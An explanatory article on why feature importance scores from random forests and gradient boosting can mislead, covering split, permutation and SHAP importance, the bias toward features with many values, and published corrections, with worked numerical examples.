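# How feature importance from random forests and gradient boosting can mislead

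## How tree ensembles choose features and how importance is scored

Feature importance scores rank the columns of a data table by how much each one contributes to a model's predictions. They are usually used in supervised learning, where someone trains a model on cases with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new cases. The table has one row per case (a patient, a passenger, an essay) and one column per measurement. Each input column is a feature, also called a predictor or variable. Random forests and gradient boosting are two popular kinds of model for such tables. Both are tree ensembles, meaning they combine many decision trees, and the software for both reports an importance score for every feature.

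Physicists used boosted trees in the analysis that led to the detection of the Higgs boson, and Microsoft's Kinect used random forests to detect human poses (Louppe, 2014, *Understanding Random Forests*). Of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015, 17 used the gradient boosting program XGBoost, according to its makers (Chen and Guestrin, 2016, *XGBoost*).

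People often want a model's feature ranking more than its predictions. A biologist with thousands of gene measurements may train a forest only to learn which genes deserve a closer look. The ranking can mislead even when the predictions are good. Training favours some kinds of feature over others, two equally accurate models can rank the same features differently, and a flaw in data collection can look like a discovery. Understanding these problems requires knowing how a tree ensemble chooses features and how each importance score is calculated.

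### Decision trees

A decision tree is a set of yes/no questions about a case, where the answer to one question determines the next. In a small example from Louppe, the first question is "Is X1 at most 0.7?" Cases with a larger X1 go straight to a final group, called a leaf. The rest go to a second question, "Is X2 at most 0.5?", and then to one of two other leaves. For every case in a leaf, the tree predicts the most common class among the training rows that landed there or, when the outcome is a number, their average outcome.

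Training a tree means choosing its questions. The algorithm starts with all the rows in one group, tries every feature with every useful cut-off, keeps the split that scores best, and then does the same inside each of the two new groups. The score is the drop in impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes in a group are. The most common version is Gini impurity, which for a group with shares p and 1 − p of two classes equals

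1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Gini impurity is 0.5 for an even mix of two classes and 0 for a group with only one class. A split's score is the group's impurity before the split minus the impurities of the two new groups, each weighted by its share of the group's rows.

Suppose a yes/no feature splits ten cases, five of class A and five of class B. The "yes" group has four A cases and one B case, and the "no" group has one A case and four B cases. Before the split, the impurity is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.50. Each new group has impurity 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32, so their weighted average is also 0.32. The split therefore reduces impurity by 0.18. The algorithm chooses this feature if no other candidate reduces impurity more.

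The procedure is greedy: it takes the best next split and never checks whether a worse one would have led to a better tree. It works this way because finding the smallest tree that best fits the training rows is an NP-complete problem, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for it. Looking a few splits ahead takes more computation and, in the experiments Louppe cites, does not give significantly better trees.

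Another of his ten-row tables shows how greedy splitting chooses features. It has three yes/no features, coded 0 and 1, and two classes. Two rows belong to class c1, and they are exactly the rows where X1 and X2 are both 0. X3 plays no part in the rule. The Gini drops for the first split are 0.080 for X1, 0.053 for X2 and 0.003 for X3, so the algorithm splits on X1, and X2 then separates the remaining mixed group perfectly. Splitting on X3 would still have lowered the impurity a little, even though X3 is irrelevant. Louppe proves in general that the drop is never negative, and that it is zero only if both new groups have exactly the class proportions of the old one. A column of random numbers rarely produces such groups, so splitting on it nearly always lowers the impurity.

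A tree splits on a feature when doing so lowers the training loss more than any other candidate split would. Training loss is the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce; in a classification tree, impurity plays this role. The procedure doesn't test whether a feature causes the outcome, so it can choose a symptom of the outcome, or a column that correlates with it by chance in the training rows, as readily as a cause.

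### Random forests

Single trees are unstable, because changing a few rows can change the first split and therefore everything below it. A random forest grows many trees that are deliberately made to differ, then combines their predictions by voting or averaging. The version in general use, from the statistician Leo Breiman, has two sources of randomness. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, which has as many rows as the original table but is drawn at random with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others never. At each split, the algorithm considers only a small random subset of the features.

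Why hide features from a tree? If σ² is the variance of one tree's prediction, ρ the correlation between the predictions of two trees, and M the number of trees, then the variance of the average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Adding trees shrinks the right-hand term towards zero but does not change ρσ². Lowering ρσ² requires making the trees less alike, and trees that all split first on the same strong feature are very alike. Combining less similar trees can greatly reduce error. On a vowel-recognition data set with eleven classes, Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, found that the individual trees misclassified 30.4% of cases and the forest 3.4%.

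The random subset of features considered at each split also affects importance. A feature that always comes a close second would never appear in an ordinary tree, because the stronger feature would be chosen every time. In a forest, it can be chosen when the stronger feature is missing from the subset. How often that happens depends on the size of the subset, which the analyst sets.

### Gradient boosting

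Forests grow their trees independently, while boosting grows them in sequence, training each tree on the errors left by the earlier ones. Friedman (2001) set out the general method in *Greedy Function Approximation*. With squared error as the loss, the method starts by predicting the average outcome for every row. It then repeatedly computes the residuals (outcome minus prediction), fits a small tree to them, and adds the tree's predictions to the running total. For other losses, the small trees fit the negative gradient, which for each row is the direction in which moving the prediction lowers the loss fastest.

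If class A is coded as 1 and class B as 0 in the earlier ten-case example, the starting prediction is 0.5, and the residuals are +0.5 for the five A cases and −0.5 for the five B cases. In a tree with the single yes/no split, the average residual is +0.3 in the "yes" group and −0.3 in the "no" group. Boosting programs usually add only a fraction of these averages to the predictions, which is called shrinkage, to leave room for later trees. With a fraction of 0.1, the default in Friedman's experiments, the predictions move to 0.53 and 0.47. The average residual in the "yes" group is now 0.27, so the same feature is still worth splitting on, and the next tree may well use it again. A feature in a boosted model can therefore gain its importance in small amounts over hundreds of trees.

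Chen and Guestrin score a candidate split in XGBoost by its gain:

½ × [G_left²/(H_left + λ) + G_right²/(H_right + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ

G is the sum of the first derivatives of the loss over the rows in a group, and H is the sum of the second derivatives. λ penalizes large leaf values and γ penalizes extra leaves. For half the squared error, the first derivative is the prediction minus the outcome and the second is 1. The "yes" group then has G = −1.5 and H = 5, the "no" group has G = +1.5 and H = 5, and all the rows together have G = 0. Without penalties the gain is 0.45. This is the earlier 0.18 on a different scale, since Gini impurity for a two-class outcome is twice the average squared error. Setting λ to 1 lowers the gain to 0.375. The search is greedy, as in a single tree. It tries every cut-off of every feature and keeps the split with the largest gain. For tables too large for that,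 XGBoost tries only a limited set of cut-offs.

### Training rows, out-of-bag rows and held-out rows

No split can raise the training error, so a tree that keeps splitting will eventually fit its training rows perfectly, unless two rows with identical feature values have different outcomes. Good results on training rows are therefore weak evidence that the tree will predict new rows well. The standard remedy is to keep some rows out of training and measure the error on those. These held-out rows come from the same data set, however, so a quirk in how the data were collected will be present in both parts.

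Random forests can estimate their error without a separate test set. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample of N rows, which misses any given row with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N. The rows a tree did not train on are called out-of-bag. Each row can be predicted using only the trees for which it is out-of-bag, and Breiman reports earlier evidence that the resulting error estimate is as accurate as one from a test set the same size as the training set. Basic gradient boosting trains every tree on all the rows, so it needs a separate held-out set.

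*Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a worked example from the Python library scikit-learn, shows the difference. A random forest predicts which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. It classifies 100% of the training rows correctly but 81.4% of the held-out rows, because it has memorised the training data. The forest has enough splits to single out individual passengers using any column that separates them, including two columns of random numbers that the developers added to the table.

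### Split importance

The oldest way to score a feature is to add up how much its splits reduce impurity or loss. This method weights each split's reduction by the share of training rows that reached the split, sums the results within each tree, and averages the sums over all the trees. The score is called split importance. In forests it is also called Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity, and in boosting it is usually called gain. It takes almost no extra computation, since training has already computed every term.

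Friedman extended split importance from single trees to boosting, and wrote that its motivation was "based purely on heuristic arguments". As a partial justification, he ran a simulation in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten unrelated features, with weights of size 1 to 10, plus as much noise as signal. Split importance ranked the ten features correctly in all ten trials, and the scores were roughly proportional to the size of the weights. On a scale where the strongest feature has 100, the feature of weight 5 averaged 51.7 and the feature of weight 1 averaged 13.0. So the score works when features are independent, are all of the same kind, and have effects that simply add up, but real data often doesn't meet these conditions.

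In Louppe's three-feature table, a feature's importance depends on the order of the splits. The rule needs X1 and X2 equally, but the tree that splits first on X1 gives X1 an importance of 0.08 and X2 0.24. The tree that splits first on X2 gives X2 0.05 and X1 0.27. The later feature gets the larger share because the first split makes the second more effective. A forest reduces this effect by averaging over trees of both kinds.

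Since split importance uses training rows only, it also rewards memorising. In the Titanic forest one of the random columns, which had a different value for every passenger, ranked among the most important features by this score. (Split importance has a particular weakness for features of high cardinality, meaning features with many distinct values.)

### Permutation importance

Breiman proposed another approach in the same 2001 paper, which scrambles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model performs.

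1. Run the trained model on a set of rows and record its error.
2. Shuffle one feature's column among the rows, leaving the other columns and the outcome as they are.
3. Run the same model on the altered rows, without retraining, and record the error again.
4. Subtract the original error from the new one. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the differences.

In symbols, with f for the model, L for the loss and E for the average over rows and shuffles:

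importance of feature j = E[L(y, f(x with column j shuffled))] − E[L(y, f(x))]

Shuffling a feature keeps its values but breaks their connection with the outcome. On the ten cases, a tree that predicts A for "yes" and B for "no" gets eight right, an accuracy of 0.8. After a shuffle, "yes" and "no" fall on the rows at random, and the expected accuracy is 0.5. The permutation importance is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the rise in error from 0.2 to 0.5.

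No single shuffle of these ten rows can give 0.3, though. With five rows of each class and five of each answer, the accuracy after a shuffle can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. About four shuffles in five give an importance of 0.2 or 0.4, one in ten gives 0, and one in ten gives 0.6. Because single shuffles vary this much, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) advise averaging over several in *xplainfi*, which describes a software package for such scores. Scikit-learn's Titanic example uses ten. Results vary less between shuffles on larger tables. Repeated shuffling doesn't address the uncertainty that comes from the training sample, since a different sample of rows would have produced a different model.

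Permutation importance depends on whether the shuffled rows come from the training data or the held-out data. In the Titanic example, the two random columns had importances close to zero on held-out passengers, as they should. Both scored clearly higher on the training passengers, because the forest had used them to memorise those rows. When the developers stopped the trees from making leaves with fewer than 20 passengers, training accuracy fell to 81.0%, held-out accuracy was 83.2%, and the random columns lost importance on both sets of rows.

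Breiman shuffled each feature among the out-of-bag rows of each tree. He tried this method on the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, using their yes or no votes on 16 issues to predict their party. Shuffling vote 4 tripled the error. He then trained a forest on vote 4 alone and got a test error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16 votes.

The results on Breiman's diabetes data were less clear. Feature 2 had by far the highest permutation importance, followed by feature 8 and then feature 6. The error was 29.7% with feature 2 alone and 23.1% with all eight features. Adding feature 8 to feature 2 reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding feature 6 instead reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman's explanation is that feature 8 carries some of the same information as feature 2 (he once writes 6 where the error rates show he means 8). If two columns are identical, a forest will use each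 about half the time, so shuffling either one raises the error, even though a model that has one gains nothing from the other. A feature's conditional importance is what it adds once the other features are known, and for feature 8, given feature 2, it was close to zero. Shuffling one of two related columns can also produce rows unlike any real case.

### SHAP

SHAP explains single predictions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the features as the players and the prediction as the payout. More exactly, SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. Averaging the absolute values of each feature's shares over many rows gives a score for ranking the features.

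The ten-case tree predicts a probability of 0.8 for class A in the "yes" group and 0.2 in the "no" group, with an average of 0.5. Its only feature receives the whole difference from that average, +0.3 or −0.3, so the feature's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.3. The agreement with the permutation importance is a coincidence. Burk and colleagues point out that mean absolute SHAP is on the scale of the model's output, whereas permutation importance measures a change in loss, and the two diverge as soon as the model is wrong. If the same tree meets twenty new cases, with five of class A and five of class B in each group, the feature is worthless for predicting them.

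| Score for the yes/no feature | Ten training cases | Twenty new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Split importance | 0.18 | 0.18 (fixed at training) |
| Permutation importance (accuracy lost) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The tree still relies on the feature as heavily as before, and SHAP values correctly reflect this. Only the permutation score uses the true outcomes of the new cases.

### Three questions behind a ranking

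People who ask which features matter may have any of three things in mind.

Readers of importance scores may want to know which features this particular model uses. Split importance, permutation importance and SHAP all describe a fitted model, each in its own way. The Titanic forest uses a column of random numbers, which is useful to know when debugging the model but not when studying the history of the sinking.

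Analysts may instead want to know which features help prediction in a population, regardless of which model they train. This requires rows outside the training set and usually retraining, because a model trained without one feature can often use another in its place. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to a fitted model from its importance to a learning algorithm, which is estimated by refitting on many samples, and its importance to the best possible prediction rule, which can only be approximated with a strong model. A direct method is to train once with the feature and once without it, then compare the errors on new rows. Breiman's reruns on the diabetes data were an early, similar approach. The results may not carry over to another population, since a feature that helps among one hospital's patients may not help at another.

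None of these scores can show what produces the outcome or what would change it. Burk and colleagues state that feature importance does not imply a causal effect. Vote 4 is nearly enough to tell a Republican from a Democrat, but voting differently on that bill would not change anyone's party. Molnar and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts tomorrow's weather from whether the ground is wet today. Wet ground predicts well because it carries information about today's weather, which influences tomorrow's. If today's weather is missing from the table, wet ground may well rank first by every score described here, on both training and held-out rows, even though wetting the ground would not change tomorrow's weather.

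## Why random forests favour features with many values

Random forests tend to give high split importance to features that take many different values, even when those features have nothing to do with the outcome. In scikit-learn's Titanic forest, a column of random numbers ranked among the most important features. Age and fare also take many values, so the same effect may have raised their scores, but real data alone can't show by how much because nobody knows their true importance. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) measured the effect on artificial data, where they knew each feature's true importance.

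### A simulation with no signal

Strobl and colleagues generated artificial tables with 120 rows and five features, and a simulated coin flip decided the class of each row. X1 was continuous, so every row had its own value. X2, X3, X4 and X5 were categorical, with 2, 4, 10 and 20 equally likely, unordered categories. The researchers generated every column independently, so none of the features could help predict the class, and a fair score would be the same for all five.

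They made 1,000 of these tables, trained random forests on each, and recorded three scores. The simplest was selection frequency, the number of times the forest splits on a feature. The other two were Gini importance and permutation importance.

Selection frequency rose with the number of categories. Gini importance was even more biased, strongly favouring the continuous feature and the features with many categories. Louppe later repeated the experiment on a table of the same design, using entropy instead of Gini impurity, and X1 and X5 each scored nearly three times as high as X2. Strobl and colleagues found the bias in averages over 1,000 runs, so it isn't due to chance in one sample, and repeating the whole study would produce the same wrong ranking.

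Permutation importance did better on average, with a mean close to zero for all five features, as it should be. But its spread from run to run was largest for X5, which has 20 categories, and smaller for X1 and the features with fewer categories. A researcher normally has one data set, not 1,000, and in a single run X5's importance could be well above or well below zero.

The spread has the same cause as the bias in Gini importance. The forest splits on X5 often and near the top of its trees, where many rows pass through. Shuffling X5 therefore changes the predictions for many rows, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. X2 appears in fewer trees and lower down, so shuffling it affects few rows and its score stays near zero.

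Strobl and colleagues then made X2 informative. In the strongest version, observations in one of its categories had a 30% chance of belonging to class A, and those in the other had a 70% chance. Gini importance still did not distinguish X2, since its average score was only slightly higher than when X2 was useless. Average permutation importance was highest for X2, but in single runs a useless feature with many categories could score higher. X2 came first in 92.8% of runs with the 30/70 split. With a 45/55 split it came first in 19.4%, which is no better than picking one of the five features at random.

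The bias also made the predictions worse. Anyone who knew the 30/70 rule would misclassify 30% of new cases, while the forest misclassified 40.3% because it made many of its splits on useless features.

### Counting the possible splits

The usual explanation is that features with many values have more possible splits, and so more chances to score well. At each node, the algorithm compares the best split of every candidate feature. A feature with k unordered categories can send each category left or right, which gives 2^k arrangements. Swapping the two sides gives the same split, and putting every category on one side doesn't split the data, which leaves 2^(k−1) − 1 possible splits. A continuous feature with a different value in each of n rows has n − 1 possible cut-offs.

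| Feature | Possible first splits with 120 rows |
|---|---|
| X2 (2 categories) | 1 |
| X3 (4 categories) | 7 |
| X1 (continuous) | 119 |
| X4 (10 categories) | 511 |
| X5 (20 categories) | 524,287 |

These 524,287 chances are not independent, since many of the splits differ only in where one category goes. A rough calculation shows how much they still help. Suppose each category of X5 has exactly six rows. By chance, some categories will have four or more rows of class A and others two or fewer. A split can put the A-heavy categories on one side and the B-heavy ones on the other, giving sides with about 66% and 34% of class A on average. That lowers Gini impurity by about 0.049, although X5 is pure noise.

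A useless feature with two categories has only one split, and its average drop is about 0.004, or one twelfth as much. If a two-category feature is informative, with 40% of one category and 60% of the other in class A, its true drop is 0.02, and X5 will still usually win the first split. If the shares are 30% and 70%, the true drop is 0.08, and the informative feature will usually win.

Zhou and Hooker (2020) report in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* that the R package randomForest searches all the groupings of categories, whereas scikit-learn needs the categories recoded as numbers first. They repeated the simulation in scikit-learn with 1,000 rows and a separate yes/no column for each category, then added up each feature's column scores. The features with more categories still scored higher.

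Gini importance can also favour some features when all of them have the same number of categories. Geneticists use forests to rank positions in the genome where people carry different variants, and these features all have the same few categories. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) simulated ten such features with no effect on the outcome, and Gini importance rose with the frequency of the rarer variant. One likely reason is that a rare variant soon disappears from the smaller groups further down a tree, so the feature can no longer split them.

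### More data does not remove the preference

Li and Melikechi (2026) proved in *Just add noise* that if no feature is related to the outcome, the probability that a tree's first split uses a continuous feature rather than a categorical one approaches 1 as the number of rows grows. The proof compares the largest impurity drop each type of feature can achieve, multiplied by the number of rows. This product stays bounded for a categorical feature, because the number of possible splits is fixed, but grows without limit for a continuous feature, because every new row adds a possible cut-off.

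The growth is extremely slow, roughly like the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rows, so a feature with 20 unordered categories can still score higher than a continuous one in any table of realistic size. This happened in Zhou and Hooker's simulation with a two-class outcome.

Continuous features also get too much credit when every feature matters. Li and Melikechi considered an outcome that is the sum of a continuous feature, a two-category feature and random noise, all independent with variance 1. The features contribute equally, so each should get half of the importance. In fully grown trees, the continuous feature's share approaches two thirds and the two-category feature's share approaches one third. A tree can split on the two-category feature only once along any branch, so that feature's score is its variance of 1. The tree keeps splitting on the continuous feature until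 it has fitted the noise as well, which adds the noise variance to that feature's score.

### Small groups of rows

Louppe disagreed with the usual explanation, or at least that it is the main one. He found the same bias in forests that choose the splitting feature at random, where having more possible splits can't make a feature more likely to be chosen. It also appeared when the cut-offs were random. He attributes the bias to trees measuring impurity on too few rows. A useless feature has a true impurity drop of zero, but the measured drop is never negative, so chance can only increase it.

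The size of this error has a simple formula if a split sends every category to its own branch and entropy is the impurity measure. Entropy is 1 bit for an even mix of two classes and 0 for a single class. For a useless feature with k categories, an outcome with c classes and N rows in the group, the average measured drop is approximately

(k − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

With 120 rows and two classes, this error is 0.114 bits for 20 categories and 0.006 bits for two. Both errors double in a group of 60 rows and keep growing further down the tree as the groups get smaller.

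The total importance in a fully grown tree is also fixed. Once the tree has separated the classes completely, its impurity drops add up to the entropy of the outcome, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. Even if none of the five features is informative, the whole bit is divided among them, and most of it goes to the features that the tree can split on many times.

To test the diagnosis, Louppe limited the depth of the trees in the same five-feature design. With a 40/60 signal in X2, random choice of features and only one split per tree, X2 scored nearly six times as high as each of the others. The useless features overtook it in deeper trees. When all five features competed at every split, X2 generally scored lower than with random choice. It stood out more clearly only when the signal was strong and the trees had one or two levels. Louppe concluded that competition makes the bias worse but does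 not cause it. He recommended stopping trees early, or counting only impurity drops measured on enough rows.

Neither explanation is sufficient alone. The bias appears even when features are chosen at random, which competition can't explain. Small groups don't explain Li and Melikechi's result, because it also holds for trees that split only groups containing a fixed share of all the rows. In large groups the false drops are tiny, but the continuous features are still chosen for the splits and so collect nearly all of the total importance.

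Zhou and Hooker also found that shallow trees reduce the problem but don't remove it. They generated 1,000 rows with one weakly informative two-valued feature and nine uninformative ones, most of which had more values. In trees of depth 3, the informative feature's average rank by split importance was 4.1 out of ten for a two-class outcome. In trees of depth 10, it ranked last in all 100 runs.

### Duplicated rows

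Strobl and colleagues found that the bootstrap samples used to train the trees are another source of bias. They used a chi-squared test to check for an association between each useless categorical feature and the outcome. On the original tables, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no association. On bootstrap samples of the same tables, the p-values shifted towards zero, and the shift was larger for features with more categories.

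Omitting some rows and repeating others exaggerates any chance pattern in the original table. Resampling adds roughly as much random variation as the original sampling did, so the test statistic is about twice as large as it should be. A test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate then has a rate of about 17% for a feature with two categories and about 72% for one with 20. Adding rows to the table doesn't help, because the bootstrap sample grows with it, but drawing a smaller sample without replacement does.

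### Useless columns in real data

In ordinary forests, the bootstrap contributes much less to the bias towards many-valued features than the choice of splits does. Scikit-learn's Titanic example shows the effect of split choice with two random columns, one with a different value for each passenger and one with only three values. The first had a far higher split importance because it has more values. Among the real features, split importance ranked the numerical ones highest, while permutation importance on held-out passengers ranked sex and ticket class highest, which have two and three values.

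Zhou and Hooker added a random column to US census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Split importance ranked the random column third among 14 features and also put the census sampling weight in the top three. The sampling weight is the number of people in the population that a respondent represents, and there is little reason to expect it to predict income. Three corrected scores gave the random column a value near zero and ranked the sampling weight last.

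Ordinary split importance did better in their test on Boston house prices, where almost all the features are continuous. It agreed with the corrected scores on the two most important features, though the random column still scored higher than a few real ones. Strobl and colleagues likewise consider the original forest scores safe from this bias when all the features are continuous, as in most gene expression studies, or when all have the same number of categories.

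Strobl and colleagues reanalysed a data set with both categorical and continuous features, which biologists had used to study RNA editing in thale cress, a small plant. In RNA editing, a cell changes single letters of an RNA molecule after copying it from DNA. The data set has 876 sites, each edited or not edited, and 43 features. The 40 neighbouring letters and the site's position in the genetic code have four categories each, and the other two features are continuous estimates of folding energy. The earlier study had used Gini importance, and Strobl and colleagues' permutation scores largely confirmed its results, though the ordinary forest separated relevant from irrelevant features less clearly than their alternative did.

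Zhou and Hooker later computed Gini importance on the same data. All the methods gave the same top three features, which were the letters directly before and after the site and one folding energy. Because of the bias, the other folding energy ranked fourth by Gini importance, but much lower by the out-of-sample score and by the score from Strobl and colleagues' forest.

### Conditional inference forests

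Strobl and colleagues recommend building the forest from conditional inference trees, which choose the feature and the cut-off in separate steps, whereas an ordinary tree chooses both in a single search.

1. Test each candidate feature for association with the outcome and compute a p-value.
2. If no p-value is small enough, stop splitting this group.
3. Otherwise choose the feature with the smallest p-value.
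4. Only then search for the best way to split on that feature.

A feature with 20 categories shows more chance variation than one with two, so the test requires a stronger association to give it the same p-value. Each tree trains on 63.2% of the rows, drawn without replacement, to avoid the bootstrap effect. With both changes, the useless features in the simulation had equally low selection frequencies, and the spread of their permutation importance no longer grew much with the number of categories. With the new trees but the old bootstrap, some bias remained.

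The table compares this forest with the ordinary one when X2 is informative. "Ranked first" is the share of 1,000 runs in which X2 had the highest permutation importance. The lowest possible error is the error someone would make if they knew the rule.

| Class A in X2's two categories | Ranked first, ordinary | Ranked first, conditional | Error, ordinary | Error, conditional | Lowest possible error |
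|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% / 55% | 19.4% | 37.0% | 49.5% | 48.8% | 45% |
| 40% / 60% | 41.3% | 72.9% | 48.2% | 45.8% | 40% |
| 35% / 65% | 70.1% | 94.3% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 35% |
| 30% / 70% | 92.8% | 99.4% | 40.3% | 33.8% | 30% |

The main drawback of conditional forests is computing time. On the RNA data, with sampling without replacement, an ordinary forest took 0.18 seconds and a conditional forest took 4.82. Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, built a faster version that stops each test once its result is clear and tries only a limited set of cut-offs. Removing the first shortcut made it take 4.0 to 8.4 times as long, and removing the second 1.9 to 10.8 times as long, with almost no change in the results.

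In their benchmark, they ranked features with 17 methods on 22 classification data sets, then compared how well other models predicted from the top features. Their own conditional forest came fourth, the ordinary random forest fifth and the standard R version of the conditional forest fourteenth. A biased ranking can evidently still be good enough for choosing a predictive model's inputs, which is easier than determining which features matter.

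### Correcting the score

Other remedies keep the ordinary trees and change how the importance is calculated. The method of Nembrini and colleagues estimates each feature's bias and subtracts it. It shuffles the row order once before training and uses that order to make a second version of every feature. At each split, the forest draws its candidate features from both the real and shuffled versions. A feature's score is the total impurity drop from splits on its real version minus the total from splits on its shuffled version. The shuffled version has the same number of values but no connection with the outcome, so a useless feature's score is close to zero.

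Nembrini and colleagues tested this on 100-row tables with no signal, repeating each simulation a million times. The corrected scores were symmetric around zero regardless of the number of categories, although their spread still rose slightly as that number grew. The method is also fast. On genetic data from 364 people with 380,157 features, ordinary split importance took about 7 minutes, the corrected version 9 minutes, and permutation importance 6 hours.

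However, the trees do split on the reordered columns, which could make the predictions worse, especially when the forest considers few features at each split. Nembrini and colleagues therefore advise training a separate forest for prediction, so the importance scores come from a different forest than the one that makes the predictions. They did not test the method on correlated features, which cause other problems.

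Zhou and Hooker instead check every split against rows that the tree has not seen, such as its out-of-bag rows. They replace the two-class Gini impurity, 1 − p₁² − p₂², with

1 − p₁p₁′ − p₂p₂′

where p₁ and p₂ are the class shares among a group's training rows, and p₁′ and p₂′ are the shares among its unseen rows. Take a split that puts 80% of class A on one side and 20% on the other in training, which gives a Gini drop of 0.18. If the unseen rows show the same shares, the drop is still 0.18. If they are evenly mixed on both sides, the new impurity is 0.5 before and after the split, and the drop is zero. A split can also get a negative score, which ordinary split importance rules out.

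They proved that a useless feature scores zero on average if it is unrelated to the outcome in every region the trees could create. The proof covers only the average, and in their simulations the scores of features with more values still varied more. The correction needs almost no extra computation and works on an existing forest, but it doesn't change the trees. They still split on useless features, so the loss of accuracy that Strobl and colleagues found remains.

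SHAP rankings can also favour features with many values. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) replaces each SHAP value with a range and uses the cautious end of that range. In a test with independent features, this lowered the scores of useless features with many values, though the paper does not claim to remove the bias completely.

### Adding noise to categories

Li and Melikechi's remedy requires no change to the software. They code the categories as whole numbers and add a tiny random amount to each entry, so a column of zeros and ones becomes distinct values close to 0 or 1. Every feature then has the same number of cut-offs, and the original categories can still be recovered. On 51 data sets, the noise had a negligible effect on the prediction error of random forests and XGBoost.

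The noise equalises the bias across features but does not remove it. Trees can now use a useless two-category feature to memorise training rows just as well as a useless continuous one, so both get scores above zero. The ranking becomes fairer, but a positive score is still no evidence that a feature matters. Gradient boosting also favours features with many values, but the noise made little difference to its rankings.

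The idea came from a bladder cancer study in which Li and Melikechi wanted to predict whether each of 306 patients would survive for 18 months, using the patient's age, cancer stage and 423 continuous measurements of small RNA molecules. Stage has three levels and is a well-established predictor of survival, yet ordinary forests often ranked it below dozens of other features. The table shows the median rank of stage over 50 repetitions, along with results from two simulations in which the informative features were known.

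| Method | Average rank of the one informative feature among ten (Zhou and Hooker, depth 10, two classes) | Chance that an informative feature outscores a useless one (Li and Melikechi) | Median rank of cancer stage among 425 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split importance | 10.00 | 0.80 | 36 |
| Conditional inference forest | 1.88 | 0.92 | 40.5 |
| Corrected score of Nembrini and colleagues | 1.93 | not tested | not tested |
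| Out-of-sample score of Zhou and Hooker | 1.69 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Noise added to categories | not tested | 0.94 | 1 |

Zhou and Hooker's method did best in their own simulation, and Li and Melikechi's did best in theirs, so the small differences between the corrected methods mean little. In the simulations, all of them differed much more from ordinary split importance than from each other. The cancer data are harder to judge because the true ranking is unknown. Still, stage is a known predictor, and the conditional inference forest, which removes the preference for many-valued features, did not rank it near the top or any higher than the ordinary forest did.

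## Why gradient boosting favours categories with many levels

Gradient boosting also favours features with many values, and several corrections developed for forests don't carry over to it. *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2023) points out that the theory behind Zhou and Hooker's score assumes squared error, while boosting libraries support many loss functions. Conditional inference trees are too slow for a model with hundreds of trees.

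Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the bias on an artificial table with three features. X1 is a yes/no feature, X2 has six equally likely categories, and X3 is a continuous number from a standard normal distribution. The outcome follows the rule

y = 0.1 × X1 + ε

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Only X1 has any effect. Over 1,000 repetitions, which the paper shows as box plots without printing the numbers, the two useless features had higher split importance than X1.

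X1's effect is real but tiny. If its two values are equally common, it contributes a variance of 0.1² × 0.25 = 0.0025, and the noise variance is 400 times as large. A fair score would still rank X1 first and give the other two variables an average score of zero.

### The gain formula

Chen and Guestrin's gain formula uses g and h, the first and second derivatives of the loss for each row. For log loss, the usual loss for yes/no outcomes, g is the predicted probability p minus the outcome and h is p(1 − p).

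Suppose the library adds the same correction w to the prediction for every row in a group. With G and H for the sums of g and h over the group, and λ for the penalty on large corrections, the penalized loss changes by approximately

G × w + ½ × (H + λ) × w²

The best correction is −G/(H + λ), and it lowers the loss by ½ × G²/(H + λ). A split replaces one group with two, so its gain is the reduction from the two new groups (L and R) minus the reduction from the old one, less the charge γ for the extra leaf:

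gain = ½ × [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ)] − γ

AMD's *Exploring XGBoost* derives the formula in this way.

### A split on noise, by hand

Suppose a dataset has twelve rows, six with outcome 1 and six with outcome 0, and the current prediction is 0.5 for every row. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient g is −0.5 for the 1s and +0.5 for the 0s, and the second derivative h is 1 for every row. One feature has six categories with two rows each and is unrelated to the outcome. The most likely arrangement by chance is that one category has two 1s, another has two 0s, and the other four have one of each.

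Splitting off the category with two 1s gives G_L = −1 and H_L = 2 on one side, and G_R = +1 and H_R = 10 on the other. Without penalties, the gain is

½ × [1/2 + 1/10 − 0] = 0.30

The table also has a yes/no feature that does predict the outcome. Four of the six "yes" rows have outcome 1, and so do two of the six "no" rows. Its gain is ½ × [1/6 + 1/6] = 0.17, so the algorithm splits on the useless feature instead and credits it with a gain of 0.30. Setting λ to 1 reduces the gains to 0.21 for the useless feature and 0.14 for the yes/no feature, which narrows the gap but doesn't reverse the order. γ can't reverse it either, because it lowers every candidate's gain by the same amount.

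The useless feature scores best because the algorithm uses the same twelve rows both to find the best-looking grouping of its categories and to measure how good that grouping is. With six categories, there are 31 groupings to choose from.

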